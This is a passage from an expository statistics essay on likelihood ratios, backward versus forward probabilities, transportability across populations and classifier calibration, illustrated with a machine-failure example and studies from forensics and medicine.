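A lower Cllr is better, and a useless system that always reports a ratio of 1 gets a Cllr of 1. A report of 4 adds 0.32 to the first average's total if the machine fails and 2.32 to the second's if it doesn't. A more confident mistake adds much more, such as 6.66 for a report of 100 on a healthy machine.

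The formula is the log loss, in base 2, of someone who starts from even odds, with both outcomes counted equally. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) shows that it also averages over users with other priors and costs. If a machine fails after a report of r, every user whose threshold is above r has left it running and pays for a breakdown. With a certain weight on each threshold, these losses add up to a total proportional to log(1 + 1/r). If the machine is healthy, the users whose thresholds are below r pay for a needless repair, and their losses add up to log(1 + r) on the same scale.

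The weights are a choice and may not suit every user. The same paper tested different weights on about 80 million speaker comparisons. For users who needed high thresholds because they could tolerate very few false alarms, training with more weight on those thresholds worked better than ordinary logistic regression. The conversion from scores to log ratios was a straight line, which could not be accurate at every threshold. A factory with very rare failures should therefore check the ratios near its own threshold as well as the overall Cllr.

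### Ratios from neural networks

In theory, any good neural classifier can supply the ratio. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, explain how scientists use this fact when they can simulate an experiment but can't write down the probability of its results. They train a network on equal numbers of samples from two distributions, p₁ and p₂, to tell which distribution a sample came from. The output f that minimises the log loss is p₁/(p₁ + p₂), so f/(1 − f) is p₁/p₂. With f = 0.8, the ratio is the engineer's 4.

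Bayesians and frequentists can then use the same network. Dax and colleagues describe a version that learns the ratio of an observation's probability under a particular value of a physical quantity to its average probability. A Bayesian multiplies this ratio by her prior for the quantity to get a posterior. A frequentist divides the ratio for one value by the ratio for another, which cancels the average, and uses the results to build confidence intervals.

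If the two training classes differ in size, the odds need correcting for their proportions. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies the method to systems that check the work of AI agents, makes this correction at every step of an agent's task. In its experiments, a few hundred labelled cases were enough to control the false alarm rate.

Raw outputs often don't meet the theory's requirements. Negroni and colleagues note that the log odds of a network's output are on the right scale but may still violate the consistency condition. They tried four sources of data for converting their detectors' outputs into likelihood ratios. Only one, which pooled fake speech from several synthesisers and used it for all five detectors, brought the combined Cllr below 1, to 0.638 at best. With the other three, the system did worse than one that always reports a ratio of 1.

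Vergeer avoids a separate conversion by training directly on Cllr. The task is to decide whether two glass measurements come from the same pane, using the concentrations of 18 elements. The model assumes normal distributions both for the differences between panes and for the differences between repeated measurements of one pane. Vergeer divided 1,053 panes into equal groups for training, validation and testing, and repeated this 21 times with different random divisions. The best version reached an average Cllr of 0.034 on the test panes. An earlier feature-based system had scored 0.15 on similar glass data, but the laboratory's existing system, which recalibrates its ratios afterwards, did better, at 0.022. For now, recalibrated ratios are still the better choice for a user who cares most about accuracy, although they no longer compare the probabilities of the measurements themselves.

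### One number or an interval?

The engineer's ratio of 4 came from records in which 40 of 1,000 machines that failed and 10 of 1,000 healthy machines showed these readings. Different records would have given somewhat different counts, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2 to 8. At the fleet's base rate, that range corresponds to a probability of failure between about 10% and 30%. If the table had held only 100 machines of each type, with 4 and 1 showing these readings, the ratio would still have been 4 but the interval would have run from about 0.5 to 35, so someone who sees only the ratio cannot tell how precise it is.

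Forensic statisticians disagree about whether to report such an interval. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood* that a court should get a single value. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* gives a practical reason: a court that receives an average log ratio and a spread has no rule for combining them with its prior odds. To include the uncertainty in the single value, a Bayesian expert averages the probability of the evidence over all plausible settings of the model, once for each hypothesis, and divides one average by the other.

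If the engineer uses the earlier formula, which adds 1 to each count and 2 to each number of machines, her ratio becomes 41/11, or about 3.7, for the large table and 5/2, or 2.5, for the small one. The small table now gives weaker evidence because it has less data, and she can still multiply either ratio by her prior odds.

*Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply to Taroni and colleagues, agrees with them that the likelihood ratio is the best way to evaluate evidence but argues that its uncertainty should be addressed. Biedermann (2016) favours a single number and responds to the opposing argument that systems trained on different data output different ratios for the same evidence. A frequentist regards this variation as a property of the method that users should know about.

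The single number is more useful than the interval for a decision today. With the small table, 2.5 gives a probability of failure of about 12%, well above the 2.4% at which intervention becomes worthwhile, so the engineer should intervene. But the 2.5 depends on a prior for the two shares, and the proposal was supposed to keep the expert's priors out of the report. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* warns that choosing this prior is hard. The interval needs no such prior and shows how far more records might move the ratio, but not what to do in the meantime. With the large table the disagreement hardly matters, since 3.7 and 4 lead to 16% and 17%. With the small one, the engineer would do best to ask for the counts, from which a Bayesian and a frequentist can each calculate what they want.

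Vergeer's system suggests another way for Bayesians and frequentists to cooperate. It averages over uncertainty about how much measurements of the same pane vary, as a Bayesian would, and this improved its Cllr on the test panes. That improvement is enough reason for a frequentist to accept the averaging.

### Facts already settled

These successes all concern facts that were settled before anyone calculated a ratio, such as whether two recordings came from the same speaker, whether two pieces of glass came from the same pane, or whether a computer was under attack when the alarm sounded. The user doesn't know the answer, but it helped to produce the evidence. The engineer's ratio of 4 compares how common today's readings are among machines that will fail with how common they are among machines that won't, but her own machine's outcome hasn't happened yet.

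## What goes wrong when we condition on an event that has not happened yet?

The engineer's 17% is a *forward probability*, the probability of an unknown outcome given what she knows now. The 4% and 1% in her likelihood ratio are *backward probabilities*, which assume an outcome and give the probability of a present observation. The best-known examples come from medicine, where a test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Some statisticians think nobody should use backward probabilities to make predictions, because these probabilities assume what the user wants to find out. That objection combines several difficulties, only some of which involve time.

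### One table, two ways to split it

The algebra isn't the problem. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, start from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, meaning how often each forecast occurs together with each outcome. Take the classifier from earlier that outputs only 0.8 or 0.2, and a fleet of 1,000 machines of which 5% fail. The joint distribution is a table with four cells:

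| | Fails | Keeps running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.8 | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Scores 0.2 | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Someone who reads along the rows first notes that 23% of machines score 0.8, then that 17.4% of those fail, compared with 1.3% of the others. Murphy and Winkler call this the calibration-refinement factorization. Someone who reads down the columns notes that 5% of machines fail, that 80% of the failures score 0.8 (the sensitivity) and that 80% of the rest score 0.2 (the specificity). This is the likelihood-base rate factorization. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, sets out both as products, which in words are:

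share of cases with this forecast and this outcome = share with this forecast × share of those that have this outcome

share of cases with this forecast and this outcome = share with this outcome × share of those that got this forecast

Either set of three numbers is enough to rebuild the whole table. For example, the share of machines that both score 0.8 and fail is 0.174 × 0.23 in one direction and 0.8 × 0.05 in the other, and both products are 4%. Some forecasters in Brown's survey could choose among 13 probabilities, and a table of such forecasts has 26 cells. Either split then takes 25 numbers, because the shares must add up to 1.

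The splits do draw attention to different qualities of a forecast. *Risk Predictions*, a textbook chapter for medical researchers, describes two hypothetical laboratories that predict whether a cancer will return within five years. Both sort 300 patients into the same three groups of 100. One laboratory gives the groups risks of 50%, 35% and 20%, and the other gives them 25%, 10% and 5%. The cancer returns in 33, 17 and 11 patients. If a doctor treats only the top group, the sensitivity is 54% with either laboratory, because that group contains 33 of the 61 recurrences. All the other column shares are also the same for both laboratories. Only the rows show that the first laboratory's risks are too high and the second's are too low.

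A backward probability is therefore as well defined as a forward one once the 30 days are over and someone has filled in the table. Problems arise when the engineer has to use a backward probability before then.

### The user knows the row but not the column

When the engineer makes her decision, she knows her machine's row but not its column. Harrell (2017), in *Clinicians' Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, objects to "conditioning on what is unknowable to predict what is already known". He imagines a baseball announcer who says, after a batter gets a hit, that the chance the batter is left-handed is now 0.2. Spectators can already see which hand he bats with, and before he batted they wanted to know his chance of getting a hit.

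Harrell also considers the backward route a detour. Medical students learn to take a test's sensitivity and specificity, add the prevalence of the disease, and put all three into Bayes' rule. In the fleet above, this gives

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 = 17.4%

The 0.8 is 40/50 and the 0.05 is 50/1,000, so the 50 cancels when we multiply them. The 950 cancels in the same way, so the engineer could have divided 40 by 230 directly.

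Calculating the probability from sensitivity and specificity can also introduce errors that reading it directly from the rows avoids. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive, because the confirming procedure is painful. Suppose the engineer follows up every machine that scored 0.8 but only a random half of those that scored 0.2. Her records then show 40 failures and 190 healthy machines in the top row, and 5 failures and 380 healthy machines in the bottom row. The sensitivity appears to be 40/45, or 89%, and the specificity 380/570, or 67%, when both are really 80%. The share of machines that failed is still 17.4% in the top row and 1.3% in the bottom row. As Harrell points out, statisticians have formulas to correct the sensitivity and specificity, but the corrections cancel out when we use Bayes' rule to get back to the probability of disease.

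This argument is strong when the table comes from following an ordinary group of cases forward in time. It does not apply directly to the engineer's balanced training table, where the column shares match the fleet's but the row shares do not. Harrell accepts that backward probabilities make sense for samples collected by outcome. He would still estimate the forward probability directly and then correct it for the base rate, which is equivalent to using the earlier odds formula.

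Backward probabilities are also easy to misread. *The Post Hoc Pitfall* (de Alencar Neto and Santos-Neto, 2024) describes a patient without symptoms whose electrocardiogram shows a warning sign of a blocked artery. The sign has a specificity of 94%, which a doctor could mistake for a 94% probability of a blockage. But its sensitivity is only 41%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.41/0.06, or 6.8. If 1% of such patients have a blockage, the sign raises the probability to about 6.5%. The paper recommends teaching likelihood ratios, since a doctor who hears "6.8 times the odds" has to ask what the odds were before the test. That should prevent the misreading, although the ratio is still made of two backward probabilities.

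### Looking back from a known failure

Researchers can distort the table itself when they choose past cases by outcome and then look back a fixed time. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in models trained to predict childbirth from medical insurance claims. The training data were one month of records from three months before each delivery, and matched records from people who did not deliver. The models did well on test cases selected in the same way. They did far worse when they had to use everyone's January records to predict who would give birth that year, since many women who deliver in late autumn are not yet pregnant in January, or only just. Models trained on January records from the start performed at a level between these two results. A more powerful method made the problem worse, as a neural network beat logistic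 regression on the test cases selected by outcome but did worse than it on the January task.

The engineer could make the same mistake. Suppose every failing machine vibrates heavily during its last three days, and 1% of machines vibrate heavily at any other time. If she takes her training readings from the day before each failure, heavy vibration appears in 100% of failures and 1% of healthy machines, so its likelihood ratio is 100. With a base rate of 5%, the probability of failure is then 84%. But on an ordinary day, only about a tenth of the machines that will fail within 30 days are in their last three days. Heavy vibration therefore appears in about 11% of the machines that will fail, so the ratio is about 11 and the probability is 36%.

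Both ratios are correct backward probabilities, but one conditions on "fails tomorrow" and the other on "fails within 30 days". The engineer can avoid confusing them by taking readings on dates that don't depend on the outcome, as Amer and Long did when they described each hard drive on the first day of a quarter. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in published medical research. One study had linked a blood protein to heart attacks by measuring it in patients who had just had a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated how the protein might have risen gradually before the attack. In their simulations, doctors measuring it at random earlier times would have seen an association 17% to 64% as strong as the reported one.

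### Watching a game more than once

Forward and backward probabilities also differ when someone checks the data repeatedly. The US National Football League's records for the 2008 to 2023 seasons cover 4,327 games, and the home team lost or tied 1,907 of them. Suppose a fan checks the score during each game, and predicts a home win and stops watching once the home team is at least 10 points ahead. Among the 1,907 games, the share in which the fan wrongly predicts a win grows with the number of checks, and passes 15% when checks are frequent. This share is a backward probability because it is conditional on the home team not winning.

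Another fan stops watching when the league's forward probability of a home win first reaches 0.9, with at least five minutes left. That happened in 1,985 games. The forecast averaged 0.913 when the fan stopped, and the home team won 91.3% of those games, even though this fan checked after every play. With a threshold of 0.8, the fan would have been right slightly more than 80% of the time.

This works because a good forecast already takes into account everything that has happened in the game, including whatever made the fan stop. For the same reason, if the engineer checks her machine every day and intervenes when its probability of failure first passes the threshold, the probability on that day means the same as it would if she had checked only once. By contrast, checking every day increases the chance of at least one false alarm. If each healthy machine has a 1% chance of a false alarm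 on any day, independently of the other days, 26% of healthy machines will have at least one in 30 days.

A frequentist can reply that the 26% is a real problem, because those machines will get needless repairs and the factory manager will want to know how many. The second fan's rule has an error rate of this kind too. About 173 of the 1,985 games didn't end in a home win, which is 9% of the 1,907 games that the home team didn't win. The comparison also somewhat favours forward probabilities, because the league's model takes account of how much time is left and a 10-point lead doesn't. The agreement between 0.913 and 91.3% depends on the league's forecasts being good. If the engineer's scores fluctuate for reasons unrelated to failure, the first score above a threshold is especially likely to be an overestimate, and frequent checks will make this worse.

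### Has the needle already spun?

*Risk Predictions* explains the difference between diagnosis and prediction with a spinning needle on a disc, part of which is red. The size of the red part represents the patient's risk, and the patient develops the disease if the needle stops on red. We use a diagnostic test to find out where the needle stopped. A prediction can only estimate how large the red part is, because the needle hasn't spun yet.

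Sensitivity and specificity have different ceilings in diagnosis and prediction. A perfect diagnostic test would have 100% of both, but a prediction can fall short even when it uses everything there is to know. Suppose that 20% of old machines and 5% of new ones fail within 30 days, that half of the fleet is old, and that nothing else about a machine affects its risk. An inspector who reads every machine's age correctly then has all the relevant information. If the inspector predicts that the old machines will fail and the new ones will not, the predictions identify only 80% of the failures and only 54% of the machines that keep running. Specificity is so low because most old machines happen to survive the 30 days, and each one that does counts as a false positive.

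The distinction matters more to frequentists than to Bayesians. To a frequentist, a disease that is already present is a fixed state that happens to be unknown, like the mass of a planet. It has no probability of its own, so he describes how the test behaves in each possible state, which calls for backward probabilities. Harrell draws the parallel with significance tests, where one minus the specificity corresponds to the rate of false alarms when there is no effect, and the sensitivity corresponds to the power to detect a real one. (He originally wrote that the p-value corresponds to one minus the specificity, and changed this after the statistician Sander Greenland pointed out that a p-value belongs to one set of data while an error rate belongs to the test.)

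A future failure is a chance event, unlike an outcome that is already settled but unknown. A frequentist has no objection in principle to talking about the share of old machines that will fail in the next 30 days, so his usual reason for keeping to backward probabilities no longer applies. A Bayesian treats the two cases alike. She gives heads a 50% probability whether the coin is in the air or under someone's hand, and she can condition on the result in both cases. She can also suppose that this machine will fail and reason from that, whether or not it ever does.

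### Events with no past cases

Estimating a backward probability requires examples of the event. Suppose the engineer installs a new type of pump, and none has failed yet. She can't calculate what share of failures show today's readings, because that share would be zero divided by zero. The formula that adds 1 to the count and 2 to the number of cases gives 1/2, but this comes entirely from the formula's prior. She can still learn how often healthy pumps show the readings, though this gives her only the denominator of a likelihood ratio. She may use it to decide to inspect any pump whose readings are very unusual.

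A record with no failures gives some information about forward probabilities, but none about the sensitivity. If 200 pumps with readings like today's have each run for 30 days without a failure, the same formula puts the probability of failure at 1/202, or about 0.5%. A frequentist can add that if the true rate were above 1.5%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures among the 200 pumps. These answers are rough, and they don't help with a pump whose readings nobody has seen before.

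When there are no records to estimate a probability from, someone has to ask an expert. *A Backwards View for Assessment* (2013) argues that experts should state probabilities from cause to effect, even if users need them from effect to cause. One reason is that the model is simpler in that direction. If a disease causes two symptoms that are otherwise unrelated, an expert can describe each symptom separately, given the disease. An expert who starts from the symptoms has to consider every combination, because the symptoms are related until the disease is known. Bayes' rule can then convert the cause-to-effect probabilities into the ones users need.

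This advice favours backward probabilities in diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms, but forward ones for the new pump. An engineer who understands seals may be able to estimate how often a seal with a certain amount of wear gives way within 30 days. It would be much harder to estimate what share of the seals that give way had that much wear a month earlier, because that also depends on how worn the other pumps' seals are.

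### Which probabilities carry over to a new population?

A likelihood ratio can change between populations even if every machine behaves exactly as before. Take the old and new machines again, with failure rates of 20% and 5% everywhere. One factory has 1,000 machines, half of them old, and another has 1,000 machines of which a fifth are old:

| | Half are old | A fifth are old |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines that fail | 100 of 500 | 40 of 200 |
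| New machines that fail | 25 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Base rate of failure | 12.5% | 8% |
| Share of failures that are old | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the other machines that are old | 45.7% | 17.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of "old" | 1.75 | 2.875 |
| Probability that an old machine fails | 20% | 20% |

Someone who moves from the first factory to the second can keep the forward probabilities of 20% for old machines and 5% for new ones. If she instead keeps the likelihood ratios and corrects for the new base rate, she gets 13% and 3%, and so expects 51 failures when 80 will occur.

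The EM procedure, which estimates an unknown base rate from the new readings, does even worse here. Starting from 12.5%, it first averages the uncorrected probabilities over the second factory and gets 8%, which is correct. But the next rounds give 5.1% and 3.3%, and the estimate keeps falling towards zero. This happens because EM assumes that the mix of readings within each outcome stays the same. Even among the machines that kept running in the first factory, 46% were old, so under that assumption a factory with 20% old machines is best fitted by a failure rate near zero.

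Now take a fault that already exists. Suppose that cracks affect vibration in the same way in every factory, so that 80% of machines with a cracked shaft vibrate, compared with 20% of sound ones. Vibration then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for a crack in any factory. If 5% of shafts are cracked, a vibrating machine has a 17% probability of having a cracked shaft, and if 20% are cracked, the probability is 50%. This time the backward probabilities stay the same between factories and the forward one changes. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) gives a medical example in which Alzheimer's disease raises the level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine. A formula for the probability of Alzheimer's given the tau level depends on how common the disease is, even if the disease affects tau in the same way everywhere.

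Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explain the pattern by the direction of cause and effect. They call a prediction *causal* if it goes from a cause to its effect, as from a machine's age to its failure, and *anticausal* if it goes from an effect back to its cause, as from vibration to a crack. Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects does not depend on how common each cause is. If so, the probability of the effect given the cause stays the same when the mix of causes changes, but the probability of the cause given the effect generally does not. For anticausal problems, they recommend first learning the probability of the effect given the cause and then applying Bayes' rule. They also warn that in causal problems,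 even if the probability of the effect given the cause is stable, a classifier learns it best for the kinds of cases that were common in training, and may need adjusting for a population made up mostly of other kinds.

This helps to settle an argument between Harrell and his readers. Clyde Schechter pointed out that doctors use the same test to screen healthy populations and to confirm a suspected disease. He argued that sensitivity and specificity are broadly the same in both uses, because they are generally physical and chemical properties of the test, while the meaning of a positive result changes enormously. Steve Pitts added that the properties of tests are more constant than the probabilities of individual patients. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* takes the same view, and tells doctors to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes. Harrell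 answered that they are less constant than people assume, and that he saw a use for them only where the data for a direct estimate are lacking.

Schechter's argument is good for a laboratory test that reacts to a virus already in the blood. It doesn't transfer to the age of a machine, because no property of ageing fixes the share of failing machines that are old. Even for diagnosis, "stable" is an approximation, because disease comes in degrees and mild cases are easier to miss. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection whose sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a hospital-based comparison of clearly infected and clearly uninfected people. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. With a base rate of 10%, a family doctor would give a positive patient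 a 78% chance of infection using the first pair of figures and a 50% chance using the second. The paper also cites a review of 23 pooled analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three showed sensitivity or specificity changing with the prevalence of the disease.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, looked for the causal pattern in published models of heart disease. If prognosis is mostly causal and diagnosis mostly anticausal, then a model's ability to separate cases from non-cases, which depends only on backward probabilities, should vary more between populations for prognosis. It did. Across 1,170 re-tests of 342 models, the changes in this ability had about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 11 of the models were diagnostic, however, and the data didn't show whether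 forward probabilities were more stable for prognosis, which is the half of the theory that the engineer would most like to see confirmed.

### Signs that are neither cause nor effect

The engineer's problem doesn't fit neatly into either type. Today's vibration can't be an effect of next month's failure, so her prediction is never strictly anticausal. But the vibration may not cause the failure either, since a crack may cause both. Van Amsterdam gives the medical example of yellow fingers, which help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. In such cases, neither the forward nor the backward probability is guaranteed to carry over.

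Suppose that half of all machines with a cracked shaft fail within 30 days and no others do, and that 80% of cracked machines vibrate, compared with 10% of sound ones. If 10% of the machines in a fleet are cracked, a vibrating machine has a 24% chance of failing, and the likelihood ratio of vibration for failure is 5.8. If 30% are cracked, the chance is 39% and the ratio is 3.6. An engineer can still get the right answer by first using Bayes' rule, with the share of cracked machines in her own fleet, to find the probability that a vibrating machine is cracked. In the second fleet this is 77%, and she multiplies it by the 50% chance that a cracked machine fails to get 39%. The first step is anticausal and the second is causal, so the vibration rates used in the first and the failure rate used in the second stay the same from fleet to fleet.

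This solution requires her to know about the crack, and real failures have many causes that nobody has measured. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) shows how much unmeasured causes can matter, using a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In its simplified model, people get the disease if they have either the variant or a substitute for it, and also have another required factor. In one population, 25% carry the variant, 15% have a substitute and 30% have the required factor, so a carrier's risk is 30%. In a second population, the shares are 30%, 20% and 40%, so a carrier's risk is 40%. For a carrier in the second population, someone who reuses the forward probability from the first will report 30%, which is too low. Someone who keeps the sensitivity and specificity and corrects for the base rate will report 43%, which is a little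 too high.

They propose a third method for users who know only the new base rate. It multiplies the odds of all three causes by the same factor, chosen so that the model matches that base rate, and here it gives 38%. They then simulated several ways the causes might vary, with 10,000 pairs of populations for each, and no method was best in all of them. Forward probabilities carried over perfectly if only the share of carriers changed. If all the causes tended to rise and fall together, the base-rate correction did better than using the forward probabilities unchanged, and the new method did better still.

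The assumption that old machines fail at 20% "everywhere" therefore needs evidence. It could be false in a damp factory, or in one with a poor maintenance crew. Forward probabilities are better to carry over if the classifier's features include the causes that differ between the two factories. An engineer who suspects that they don't should collect some outcomes in the new factory before she trusts the probabilities in either direction.

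### The information mismatch

Backward probabilities can also fail within a single population, if the user combines them with a prior based on different information. In *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025) describe a patient with a swollen calf who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. The doctor uses a checklist called the Wells score to calculate the probability of a clot from the patient's symptoms and history. She then orders an ultrasound, looks up its published sensitivity and specificity, and updates the probability with Bayes' rule. Her prior accounts for the patient's symptoms, but the published sensitivity and specificity are averages over all kinds of patients.

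If x stands for the symptoms and history, the correct rule is

odds of a clot given the scan and x = odds of a clot given x × [P(scan result | clot, x) ÷ P(scan result | no clot, x)]

The doctor has left x out of the last two probabilities, which is valid if the scan result and x are independent given disease status. Similarly, the engineer could multiply the two classifiers' ratios only if their reports were independent given the outcome. But Weisenthal and Chowdhry write the condition in symbols as independence of the test and x, without conditioning on disease status. A useful scan and a useful checklist are both related to the clot, so they will normally agree more often than chance. They are then not independent in this unconditional sense, even when the doctor's calculation is correct.

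The proper condition often fails as well. For example, a large clot tends to cause more swelling and is also easier to see on a scan. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that a positive exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but only 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If a person's probability of heart disease was 20% before the test, a positive result raises it to 81% with the first ratio and 49% with the second.

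The engineer made this kind of calculation earlier, when she heard a bearing squeal, put the odds of failure at 1 to 3, and multiplied by 4 to get a probability of 57%. The 4 came from all machines, whether they squealed or not. Suppose that among squealing machines, today's readings occur in 6% of those that fail and 3% of those that don't. The right ratio is then 2, and the probability is 40%. A squealing bearing shakes the sensors even in machines that will keep running, so part of the classifier's evidence of failure is the squeal, which she has already counted.

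Weisenthal and Chowdhry suggest that researchers either publish sensitivities and specificities for different kinds of patients or follow Harrell's advice and estimate the probability of disease directly from the test result and the patient's other characteristics. The engineer could follow Harrell's advice by adding a column for squealing bearings to her training table and retraining the classifier. Whether this helps depends on her records. If only 40 of her 2,000 past machines squealed, she has very little data on how squealing and vibration combine, and she may have to treat the 57% as a rough upper estimate until she has records of more squealing machines.

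## Is calibration a meaning that both sides can accept?

The engineer now has three numbers for one machine: the 0.8 on her screen, the 17% left after the base-rate correction, and the rough 57% that takes in the squealing bearing. Inspecting the machine won't tell her which is right, but she can look up what happened to other machines that got the same number. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for every score s that it outputs,

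**P(event | score = s) = s**

So 80% of the machines that score 0.8 must fail, and likewise for every other score.

### One equation, two readings

A frequentist reads the left-hand side as a share of cases, which anyone can count once the outcomes are known. The football league's forecasts passed a check of this kind when they closely matched the share of home wins. Nobody has to say what the probability is for a single game or machine.

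A Bayesian can read the same expression as a posterior. Suppose she knows nothing about a machine except its score, and she regards it as a random draw from a population in which the classifier is calibrated. Her probability of failure, given a score of s, is then s. She doesn't have to supply a prior, because the frequency of failure among machines with that score already reflects the population's base rate. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that for yes-no outcomes, calibration is equivalent to a version of the reflection principle from philosophy, under which someone who learns that the forecaster said s believes in the event to degree s. The paper adds that calibration doesn't oblige anyone to trust the forecaster. A Bayesian who has also heard the machine's bearing squeal has evidence beyond the score, so her probability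 of failure need not be s.

Calibration therefore does well on the conditions for a shared meaning. A record of outcomes can be evidence against it, it gives a number to use in a decision, and it needs no prior that either side rejects. But a classifier is calibrated only for a particular population. The engineer's 0.8 is calibrated for her training table, where half of the machines failed. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 machines, which all score either 0.8 or 0.2, 230 machines score 0.8. If the score were calibrated for that fleet, about 184 of those 230 would fail, but only 40 do.

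### Checking and repairing scores

That check was easy because the classifier has only two scores. Most classifiers output thousands of values, so analysts usually sort the cases into bins, such as scores from 0.7 to 0.8. For each bin, they measure the gap between the average score and the share of cases in which the event happened. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For the two-score classifier in the fleet, the gaps are 0.626 and 0.187, and the weighted average is 0.288.

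Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show some error by chance. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) calculated how much in a study where language models estimated how often AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks. When each success rate was based on 40 tasks, calibrated estimates could easily have shown an error of about 4 percentage points, and every model's error was within the range that chance would explain. With 1,507 tasks per rate, chance could explain an error of at most 0.6 points, but the models' errors were between 2.1 and 4.5 points.

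If the scores fail the check, an analyst can repair them with a set of cases that played no part in training. John Platt proposed a method in 1999, now known as *Platt scaling*, that fits a logistic regression with the score as its only feature. When the scores are already probabilities, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it to their log-odds:

log-odds of repaired probability = A × log-odds of score + B

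The program sets A and B to minimise the log loss on the held-out cases. On the fleet's record it finds A = 1 and B = −2.94. Since −2.94 is the logarithm of 1/19, this is the base-rate correction, and it turns 0.8 into 17.4%. If the classifier had been overconfident and had output 0.9 and 0.1 for the same machines, Platt scaling would have found A = 0.63 with the same B, and the high-scoring machines would again have received 17.4%. The EM procedure gave 64% in that situation, but it did not use the record of which machines failed, which Platt scaling requires.

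Platt's original method also contains a small prior. It sets the target for a failure to (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, where N is the number of failures in the held-out cases. A Bayesian makes the same kind of adjustment when she treats all shares from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The other classic repair, *isotonic regression*, assumes only that a higher score shouldn't mean a lower probability. Suppose the engineer sorts 1,000 machines into five equal groups by a finer score and finds these failures:

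| Score | Failures among 200 machines | Share | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 28 | 14% | 14% |

The shares fall between 0.3 and 0.5, where they should rise. The method merges these two groups, which gives 10 failures among 400 machines, and keeps merging neighbours until no share is lower than the one before it. It can follow a curve that Platt's formula can't, but it uses each group's observed share as the probability even when the group is small. The lowest group now has a probability of zero, and if one of its machines fails next month, the log loss is infinite. In the 2,184 yes-no experiments of *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), isotonic regression lowered the average squared error slightly, by 0.0025, but raised the average log loss by 0.09.

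How much a repair helps depends on the classifier. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent given the outcome, push their scores towards 0 and 1, while the neural networks of the time were well calibrated without repair. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of repair methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. For yes-no questions, Platt scaling on the log-odds and two close relatives did best on average. The gains were large for image classifiers. For older kinds of classifier on tables of data like the engineer's, the best methods beat only about 60% of their competitors, and leaving the scores alone beat about half.

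*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports less favourable results for Platt scaling, which improved the log loss in only 49.8% of cases. Beta calibration, one of the two relatives, gives log s and log(1 − s) separate weights and improved the log loss in 67.1%. Some of the strongest classifiers usually got worse after any repair, possibly because the held-out cases were no longer available for training. The engineer's scores are wrong by a factor of more than four, so she should certainly repair them, but a factory with a strong classifier trained on its own unbalanced records may do better without a repair.

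### The forecaster who always states the base rate

If 5% of the machines in a fleet fail, someone who gives every machine a 5% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated. Manokhin and Grønhaug included a predictor of this kind among the 21 they tested. It had the best average rank on one measure of calibration error, but most of the others beat it on log loss.

This forecaster lacks *refinement*, which DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) define for calibrated forecasters in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who saw only A's forecasts could produce forecasts with B's track record, adding random noise if necessary. The repaired probabilities of 17.4% and 1.3% are more refined than a constant 5%, because anyone who receives them can ignore them and always say 5%, but nobody can recover them from the constant 5%. The constant forecaster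 is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters, and the most refined says only 0 or 1 and is always right. For many pairs of forecasters between these extremes, neither is at least as refined as the other.

A scoring rule can rank those pairs too. It gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is *strictly proper* if a forecaster expects the smallest penalty only when she states the probability she believes. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not, because someone who believes that a machine has a 17% chance of failing would minimise her expected penalty by saying 0.

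The average squared error of a set of probability forecasts is known as the *Brier score*, and lower is better. If a share f of the machines with score s fail, their average penalty is (s − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra that showed why training pulls scores towards frequencies. The first term measures miscalibration. The second is smaller the closer f is to 0 or 1, so it rewards a forecaster who separates machines that fail from machines that don't. For the fleet of 1,000, averaging over all machines gives:

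| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Lack of refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
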